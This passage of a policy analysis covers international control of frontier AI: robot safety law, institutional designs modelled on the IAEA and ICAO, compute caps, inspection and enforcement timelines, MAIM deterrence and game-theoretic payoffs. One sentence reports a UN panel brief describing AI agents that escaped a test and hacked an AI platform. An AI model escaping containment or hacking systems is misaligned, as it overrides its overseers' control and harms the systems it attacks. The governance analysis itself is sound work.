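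### Safety rules for civilian robots

Factory robots can injure workers but rarely endanger people in other countries, so governments treat civilian robots mainly as a product safety issue. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, requires designers and installers to assess and reduce risks. Robots need an emergency stop and may also need fences or sensors to keep people away from a moving arm. If people share the robot's workspace, its speed and force must stay low enough not to injure them. When a technician moves the arm with hand controls at reduced speed, the limit is 250 millimetres per second. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

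The European Union's Machinery Regulation, a binding law adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, document its design and show that it meets essential safety requirements before they sell it. Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but an independent body has to assess any machine that relies on self-evolving, machine-learning software for a safety function, such as detecting a person in its path.

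The regulation also covers changes after sale. A machine's learning must not take it beyond the safety limits set in the risk assessment. Manufacturers must make each installed version of safety software traceable for five years after its upload and keep data on the software's safety decisions for one year. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely.

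These measures, which diplomats find difficult to apply to weapons, are easier to apply to civilian machines because a national authority can demand the records and take an unsafe product off the market, and a manufacturer that refuses to comply loses access to customers. The regulation excludes weapons and machinery built specially for military or police use. It also doesn't limit how many robots a company may own or require ordinary owners to hold a licence.

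The treaty drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues don't cap or license general-purpose robots as such, and neither does the civilian AI organisation that Trager and colleagues propose. There are good reasons to regulate other things first. Most injuries from robots are local, so national law can deal with them. Many companies can build robots from ordinary motors, cameras and batteries, whereas a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. The number of robots is also a poor measure of danger, since one armed machine may be more dangerous than a thousand warehouse vehicles. Where a robot's abilities come from a large AI model, a limit on training may restrict the model before anyone installs it.

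The case for international rules would be stronger if millions of capable robots in many countries received updates from the same few companies. A faulty or malicious update could then cause harm in all those countries at once. Governments could respond by agreeing on security standards for updates and requiring a way to stop the robots locally, without limiting their number.

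## The institution that would run the regime

Compute caps, chip registers and research bans need an institution to administer them. Suppose a company finishes a data centre with 20,000 AI chips in a country that has joined an AI agreement. An international office has to receive the country's declaration, and inspectors have to compare it with what is in the racks. If 200 chips are missing, somebody must judge whether the country has broken the rules or lost paperwork. The office also has to protect the commercial and perhaps military secrets in the inspectors' notes, and revise the limits as software improves. Countries that will never own such a data centre may want something in return for joining, such as access to AI models.

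One organisation could do all six jobs, or states could divide them. The designs differ most over who revises the limits and who judges compliance, because those two jobs carry the most power.

### Six designs

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts the proposals in the literature into seven models by what the institution would do. Most models cover softer work, such as building scientific consensus, coordinating national policy or distributing benefits. Only an institution of the type the paper calls "enforcement of standards or restrictions" would run a control regime in the full sense. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues describe four bodies that could exist side by side: an expert commission, an organisation that sets standards and monitors compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint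 project for safety research. They worry that the joint project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models.

The six designs below come up most often.

| Design | Who sets limits | Who inspects | Who judges compliance | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | States, by treaty | The agency's staff | A board of member states | Technical help |
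| Certification of jurisdictions | The organisation | National regulators, whom the organisation audits | The organisation | Access to markets and safe AI |
| Joint laboratory | Its members, for their own work | Nobody outside the laboratory | Nobody | Shared models |
| Scientific panel | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Shared evidence |
| Framework convention | The parties, in later protocols | Depends on the protocol | Usually a committee of parties | Often a fund for poorer members |
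| Coalition led by the US and China | A council of the two | A technical body and the two countries' own inspectors | Mainly the two countries | Security and computing for permitted uses |

Under the certification model that Trager and colleagues propose, national regulators would supervise companies and an international organisation would check the regulators. This would give foreign inspectors less access to companies' models, and so less opportunity to steal them. The organisation could also monitor firms directly for countries that lack the staff to do it. But regulators can get too close to the companies they supervise, as has happened in civil aviation, which the model is based on. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

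A joint laboratory would develop advanced AI itself. It is usually compared to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries other than the United States and China could build competitive models by pooling their computing and talent, although they would probably need to invest much more to keep up. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. Some of them have since moved to the United States, and the laboratory would have to persuade them to return. Uppsala University (2026) presents the same idea as a way for mid-sized economies to avoid both depending on foreign AI and falling behind. Neither argument is about restraint, and the laboratory would add another competitor unless other developers also accepted limits.

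A framework convention commits its parties to a general aim and leaves numerical limits to later protocols. The best precedent is ozone protection, where governments signed a convention with few firm duties in 1985 and agreed to cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical it already controls by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change binds all parties after six months, without a new ratification. Climate diplomacy started the same way but moved much more slowly, with a convention in 1992 and a first protocol with binding cuts that took effect in 2005.

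### The Baruch Plan

The boldest design of this kind dates from June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mining onwards, and license the harmless ones. The American advisers who devised international ownership thought it would make cheating obvious. If only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, anyone else who did so would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose.

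Baruch added that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union would have lost its main protection in an organisation where American allies had a large majority. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order, so that states would first ban the weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan never took effect.

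Historians disagree about whether any version could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was very unlikely to let foreign officials run Soviet mines. American leaders were just as unwilling to give up their monopoly in return for a promise. The deeper disagreement may therefore have been about who had to disarm first, rather than about the veto. This might be easier to resolve in an AI agreement, since Scher and colleagues propose that both leading countries stop at the same time. They accept that the United States would still lose its lead.

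### How the IAEA gained its powers

When the IAEA opened in 1957, it had neither of the powers Baruch wanted. States own their nuclear plants, and the agency reports violations to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. In return for inspections, it helps members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's members, now about 180, meet once a year, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes most decisions. The outgoing board chooses 13 members of the next one, mainly countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. Each governor has one vote, nobody has a veto, and most decisions need only a majority of those voting. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

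The agency had always had the right to request special inspections, but before 1991 it had never requested one to look for undeclared sites. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the Security Council ordered Iraq to accept inspections almost anywhere. That order applied only to Iraq, which had just lost a war. For other countries, the board began by making fuller use of existing agreements. In February 1992 it confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites. It also told states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of by the usual deadline of about six months before nuclear material arrived.

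North Korea refused a special inspection a year later, and the agency could only report the refusal to the Security Council. In 1995 the agency began using other measures that needed no new legal authority, such as swabbing inside declared plants for traces of undeclared work. Anything beyond that required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which binds only the states that accept it. About 140 have done so. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified.

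Six years passed between the discovery in Iraq and the protocol. If the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling threefold a year, it will drop by a factor of more than 700 in that time. An AI agency would have to acquire its powers faster. It would need the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, whereas governments gave the IAEA that right in practice only after a scandal.

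### Lowering a compute cap

Suppose testers find that models trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the cap in the MIRI agreement, have suddenly become much better at breaking into computer networks. They recommend lowering the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³.

Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body would take the case to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say because that makes the agreement easier to change. The council decides on challenge inspections by consensus. If it also sets thresholds by consensus, the cap could fall within days, but either country could block the reduction. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately, but would need approval within 30 days. That could interrupt a large run, but a developer whose government opposed the cut could wait and then resume.

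A board like the IAEA's could lower the cap with 18 of 35 votes, or fewer if some members abstained. The IAEA's board normally meets five times a year, so a vote might take up to about three months to arrange, though an urgent meeting would be quicker. But the IAEA's board has no power to tighten the limits in a treaty. An AI treaty would have to delegate that power explicitly, or every new cap would need an amendment. Amending the IAEA's statute takes a two-thirds vote of the members present, then ratification by two-thirds of all members. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the board was still short of ratifications 25 years later.

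At ICAO, the aviation agency on which the certification model is based, two-thirds of the 36-member council can adopt a safety standard. The standard takes effect after about three months unless a majority of all member states object.

| | MIRI council | MIRI emergency power | Board like the IAEA's, with delegated power | Council like ICAO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Technical body | Head of the technical body | Staff or a member state | Expert panels |
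| Who decides | The US and China | The head alone | Majority of those voting | Two-thirds of the council |
| Who can block | Either country | Either country, when approval is due | No single country | A third of the council, or later a majority of all members |
| Time | Days, if both agree | Immediate, for up to 30 days | Up to three months | Typically about two years, including preparation |

ICAO's members can also declare that they will depart from a standard. This may be tolerable for airport layouts, but it would defeat a cap that fails if one country ignores it.

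The IAEA-like board seems best in theory, because no single country can protect its own developers. But the board could hardly apply a new cap to the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips, if both had voted against it. The MIRI council avoids this problem because it can only adopt a cap that both countries support, but this also lets either of them keep an outdated cap in place for as long as it likes.

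Negotiators could keep the council and change what happens when its members disagree. An emergency cut could stay in force unless both countries voted to cancel it, and raising the cap again could require consensus. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention work similarly. Under these rules, one cautious government could hold the cap down on its own. Its rival would suspect, perhaps sometimes correctly, that it was doing so for commercial advantage.

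### What exists in 2026

No international body does any of this for AI. The United Nations General Assembly created two AI institutions in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whose three-year term began on 12 February 2026 (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). It assesses evidence but doesn't tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. Neither can set limits or send inspectors, and their mandate excludes military AI.

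The panel can still be useful. In September it published a brief on the loss of human control, which described how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. The Security Council also held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

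On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for stronger controls on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

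Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the European Commission
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

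Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, endorsed the idea of a new institution. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, and that the appeal is non-binding and does not specify thresholds.

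Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal's text is more modest, since a body that enables verification might only publish methods for others to use, and one that convenes states has no power to stop a training run. The wording leaves room for an inspectorate without committing anyone to one, which probably helped to attract signatures. The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. Its director said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments should use existing laws now, with prison terms or fines in the billions. Governments could do both, but he is right that the appeal changes nothing in the meantime.

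A second declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), followed in November. In it, governments, researchers and companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Japan, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The declaration is voluntary, and a Canadian law professor said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would fail without regulators to follow it up.

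Governments that favour international oversight don't agree on who should provide it. In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution that affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. Yet the European Commission's president had signed the September appeal for a UN-based institution. China, India and Brazil voted in favour of the draft, according to the Russian news agency TASS. The full Assembly is due to vote in December. China also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with 29 signatory countries by Mills' count.

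### Who would control the controllers

States or groups would have reason to try to take control of an organisation that can enter data centres, refuse permission for training runs and question researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the risk would be greater if the race to build superintelligence continued. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use the monitors to obtain other countries' technology.

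Inspection bodies have been misused before. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission inspecting Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The Security Council replaced the commission that December. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, of mismanagement and led a campaign to remove him. He said Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq under the organisation's inspections. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

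Dividing powers is the most familiar safeguard. IAEA inspectors collect the evidence, the agency's board judges it, and the Security Council decides what to do, so no single official can both accuse and punish a country. But each extra step takes time. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment site in August 2002, and the board didn't report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. Trager and colleagues would also divide the seats on the AI institution's board among countries with frontier AI, countries without it, and technical and civil society experts. This would make it harder for one government to capture the board, but it might not help much against capture by the industry, because many of the best technical experts have worked for AI companies.

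A narrow mandate could let inspectors determine how much compute a training run used and forbid them to look at anything else. Pass-or-fail checks on a trusted cluster would help enforce that rule. This seems workable for chips but much less so for research, where officials would have to decide which ideas the mandate covers and could broaden it a little with each decision.

States could also give the institution an expiry date, so that it had to earn its renewal. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. But any state whose consent is needed for renewal can block it. In March 2024 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, which was by then supplying Russia with weapons. If an AI cap had a known end date, developers could also stockpile chips and wait for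 it to expire. It would be safer to set expiry dates only for the most intrusive powers, such as tracking researchers, and keep the cap and the chip register in place.

Courts can review what international bodies do, although they tend to be slow. In July 2003 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then his successor had been in office for a year. In another case, the European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2001 because the Security Council had put him on a sanctions list. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that he had been denied a fair chance to answer the accusations, and the following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson's office to hear such complaints. If inspectors closed a company's data centre by mistake, the company could be bankrupt long before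 such a ruling. An AI tribunal would have to hear urgent cases within days, in closed session, with judges who could see secret evidence.

These safeguards would probably be enough for an agency that only counts chips and checks training runs, since it would have no powerful AI of its own and would depend on states to punish violators. A joint laboratory is more worrying. CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results, but a joint AI laboratory couldn't safely publish the weights of a dangerous model. If a treaty also banned everyone else from building such models, whoever controlled the laboratory would have an advantage that no court could easily take away.

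The MIRI council's two members could restrain each other, but they could also agree to exempt their own projects and hold everyone else to the cap. More than 190 other countries would start without a vote. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit other powerful states, or those with particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, which has the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, might therefore join long before Kenya.

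## Responding to violations

Suppose a country's register lists 100,000 H100-equivalents that inspectors can't find. Somebody has to ask where they went, look for them, decide whether the country broke the rules and, if so, make it stop. The accused government can delay each of these steps, and meanwhile the missing chips may be used to train a forbidden model.

### From an anomaly to a finding

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed procedure, much of it taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

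| Stage | Evidence required | How the accused can delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | An unexplained discrepancy | Blame bad bookkeeping |
| Request for explanation | Any concern | Answer on the last day, with incomplete records |
| Inspection | "Credible information" | Object to the inspectors, or veto the visit if it sits on the council |
| Finding | No stated standard | Ask for more tests, or use its veto |
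| Response | For force, "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | Offer talks or partial access |
| Restoration | Verification that the threat has ended | Surrender some of the chips |

The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves, the state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from another member can watch the site and search anyone who leaves, which makes it harder to remove the servers. But the accused and the accuser must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, so if a government has many suspicious buildings, its accusers could reach the limit before all of them are inspected.

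The draft doesn't define "credible". A sensible rule would require more evidence for more severe responses, so that a mismatch in the records could justify questioning a state but not bombing it. But a violator controls most of the evidence. The IAEA partly addresses this problem by allowing its board to report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, so a state gains less by keeping inspectors out.

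An AI agreement could likewise treat a failure to account for 100,000 chips as a violation, whatever the chips were used for. Doing the same for 200 chips would be harsh, so the council could impose extra monitoring instead. A regime with only severe penalties would probably ignore small breaches.

### Why detection must beat breakout time

Enforcement can work only if the total time needed to notice a violation, choose a response and make it take effect is shorter than the breakout time. The speed of the diverted chips sets a rough lower limit on breakout time. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second.

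| Size of the secret run, in FLOP | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the cap in both drafts | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 290 days | 29 days |

Even if the council approved an inspection as soon as the five days ran out, inspectors would not reach the site until the sixth day. By then the larger cluster could have done 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the cap. The procedure is therefore too slow to stop a state from exceeding the cap and can only stop it from going far beyond, so the cap has to be low enough to allow for that excess.

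Suppose the larger cluster is used for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If other states notice after ten days, get inspectors inside six days later and agree on a finding in another five, they have eight days left to end the run. They could cut the electricity by then if they had access to the site, but trade sanctions would hardly have begun. With the smaller cluster, they would have almost nine months. Better software would shorten both runs. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds in a year, the smaller cluster's run would take 97 days instead of 290.

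Past disputes took far longer than the 29-day run. The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council more than three years after the country's secret enrichment site was exposed. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could dispute access to a suspicious site for up to 24 days before it had to let inspectors in. That delay was tolerable for uranium, which leaves traces for years, but it would take up most of a 29-day run. The IAEA can act faster. In 1993 its board found North Korea in breach within two months of the agency's request for a special inspection, but the inspectors never got into the two sites they had asked to see.

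### Penalties without force

Cutting off cloud computing is the fastest penalty because a provider can close an account within minutes, but it works only if the violator rents its chips from a provider willing to do so. An embargo on new chips does not affect chips already installed, so it is better at preventing future violations than at stopping a current one.

The trade ban that Trager and colleagues propose for countries without certification could cover both chip sales to those countries and AI products from them. States could impose it before anyone has proved that a company did a forbidden training run, because auditors can find sooner that a regulator is too weak. The Montreal Protocol on ozone similarly restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. But customs officers can identify a drum of refrigerant more easily than a car part that an AI helped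 to design, so states would probably have to apply the ban to named companies and online services. They might also hesitate to apply it to China or the United States, whose products they would not want to lose.

Broader sanctions hurt more, but they need many governments to take part, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto United Nations sanctions. The negotiators of the Iran deal got round the veto with a mechanism that diplomats called "snapback". If a participant complained of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. No member could veto the return of sanctions, and any permanent member could force it by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

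Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them. Snapback had restored the legal duty to impose sanctions, but it couldn't make two large trading partners comply. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, and most of the Security Council ignored the attempt.

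An AI agreement could use the same principle with shorter periods. For example, permission to import chips might lapse every month unless the council renewed it. Delay would then hurt the accused state, but a hostile government could also do a great deal of damage with a false accusation.

Inspectors who are already at a declared site could act sooner. The MIRI agreement lets its technical body pause a training run it finds alarming. The agreement also requires a facility to close if nobody can verify what its chips are doing, and the council can order a violator to give up hardware. These measures can't be applied to a site that inspectors haven't found.

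### Force in the two draft treaties

Scher and colleagues would allow "protective actions" if the evidence is credible and other methods have failed or there is no time for them. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government, and must end it once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped or the chips are gone. Other members promise not to retaliate. The drafters spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one.

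The same powers apply to states that never joined. Members would first deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members need not enforce the ban on these states themselves, but they must help with reasonable enforcement measures or at least not obstruct them.

This part of the draft is legally weak. A treaty can't take away the rights of a state that hasn't accepted it, and two members' promise not to retaliate doesn't bind the country they bomb. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many international lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would accept it against a computer program that might become dangerous. Leaders might still use force if they were convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone.

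Miotti's proposed treaty provides much less. Governments would report suspected violations to the Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They would also have to prepare and rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the cap, and for cutting off access to a dangerous model. Rehearsals would help against a reckless company, but not if the government is the violator. The treaty would take effect after only two ratifications, yet it contains no sanctions and no measures against countries that haven't joined.

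### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Some analysts think states would threaten force with or without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a country that lost control of it could endanger them. Rivals would therefore watch each other's projects and disable any that came too close to superintelligence. They could start with covert interference in training runs and go on to physical attacks on data centres. Each government would hold back because it expected its rivals to respond this way.

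The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to act before a rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They propose that states agree on a ladder of responses, avoid hardening data centres in ways that look like preparation for a race, and gradually replace spying with agreed inspections.

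Critics object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that rivals must clearly communicate red lines, such as training a model with advanced hacking abilities, and be able to monitor whether anyone crosses them. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large number of AIs develop the next generation without people. They add that vague threats can also work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is.

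The example is fair, but a power cut is obvious to everyone, whereas AI research can become autonomous gradually inside a company. A developer could keep a few people nominally in charge and deny that its research had become autonomous.

Rivals might also fail to see a project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are easier to watch than new algorithms, and that DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites. Spies could miss the important project, or could wrongly conclude that chips stockpiled for a national cloud service were meant for a race to superintelligence. Each government might then attack early for fear that the other was about to.

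Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that MAIM at least gives states reasons to communicate. They expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. This reply would fail if the research took only days, as MIRI's David Abecassis has argued it might. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the whole scheme depends on rivals being able to observe dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds an AI smarter than humans.

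*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that laboratories would also need enough security to keep criminals from stealing their models, while leaving rival governments able to see and sabotage them.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic problem. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or continues and suffers an attack. If the two losses are about equal, it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage would be expensive and slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would expose the country to worse attacks. That is probably right, but the threat of worse attacks makes escalation part of the deterrent, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

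*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could gain time for safety research, and that an open race also raises the risk of war. It expects any deterrence regime to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms keep making the forbidden project easier. MAIM therefore looks much more useful as a short-term way to get governments to accept inspections than as a permanent substitute for them.

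### What happened when Iran resisted

Iran's case shows that combining pressure with relief can work for a time. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limits that lengthened its breakout time (the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb) from two or three months to about a year. It sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and let inspectors monitor the rest. In return, other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

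A state has little reason to keep complying with an agreement if penalties continue after it complies. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. By 2024, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in a week or two.

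Sabotage and force, which Scher and colleagues list among their precedents, damaged Iran's nuclear program without resolving the dispute over it. The Stuxnet computer program, reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. In June 2025, the day after the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

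UN inspectors left Iraq just before an American and British bombing campaign in December 1998, and none searched for weapons there again for almost four years. An attack on a data centre might similarly destroy most of a country's chips but end any chance of counting the rest.

A state that violates an AI agreement can't fully restore compliance, even if it gives in. Inspectors could weigh the uranium that Iran shipped out in 2015, but a state could surrender every chip and still keep a copy of the forbidden model on a storage device. Other states would have to assume that the copy existed and spend years watching for hardware that could run it.

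### North Korea and the right to leave

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA asked for a special inspection. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but a war would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to North Korean artillery. The two governments instead agreed in 1994 that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

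The agreement collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and later tightened them, but five more tests followed. The deal had kept the reactor frozen for about eight years, whereas sanctions alone did not make North Korea give up the bomb once it had one.

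Both AI drafts let a state leave if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, wording much like that of the nuclear treaty. The Miotti draft requires six months' notice and an explanation, but doesn't make the departing state give up anything. That state could keep 100,000 H100-equivalents in a declared building, obey the cap until its last day as a member, and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP 29 days later.

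Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, it remains subject to protective actions if it works towards superintelligence. A government that leaves to train a forbidden model has a strong reason to refuse these terms, so the clause depends on the threat of force. Its main benefit is early warning, because a refusal would reveal the government's intentions up to a year before its withdrawal took effect.

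### When a great power cheats

If the United States or China broke the MIRI agreement, it could veto any inspection, finding or sanctions in the council. The other could still take protective action, because the draft doesn't require the council's prior approval. The council would review that action later, but the country that took it could veto the result. Enforcement between these two countries would therefore closely resemble MAIM. Miotti's treaty has a similar gap, since both countries have vetoes as permanent members of the Security Council.

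Great powers sometimes correct their violations. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States refused to conclude new strategic arms treaties while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The United States had six years to press the Soviet Union over the radar, which was not yet operating, but a secret training run could be over in a month.

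Scher and colleagues mention some quicker remedies that they left out of their draft. Each side could install switches in the other's clusters that could permanently shut them down, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. States could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Approval that expires is the most promising remedy, because it would disable even a hidden chip once its last approval ran out. But it would require chips with locks that a government couldn't break, and older chips would have no such locks. Both governments would also have to accept that a rival could shut down computers on which their economies depended.

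Without such locks, the injured side could suspend its own compliance, the usual remedy for a serious treaty breach. That works fairly well for missiles, because a country that builds more of them regains some security. But Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. If he is right, a country that answered a secret training run with one of its own would increase the danger to everyone, itself included.

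## Why states would join or refuse

A regime needs fewer threats if its members want it to work. Whether they do depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is and who they think is ahead in developing it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps explain why two sensible governments might fail to agree.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two evenly matched governments must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. A government gets 100 points if it wins, 20 if its rival wins and 80 if both hold back. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, for an average of 60 points. Any race might also end in a disaster that leaves both with zero points. These numbers are invented, and different ones would move the tipping points below.

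If both governments put the chance of disaster at 5%, every payoff that involves a race falls by 5%:

| One government's payoff | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 80 | 19 |
| It races | 95 | 57 |

Two governments deciding whether to race face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 57 points each, although they would each get 80 if neither raced.

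Now suppose both put the chance of disaster at 40%:

| One government's payoff | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 80 | 12 |
| It races | 60 | 36 |

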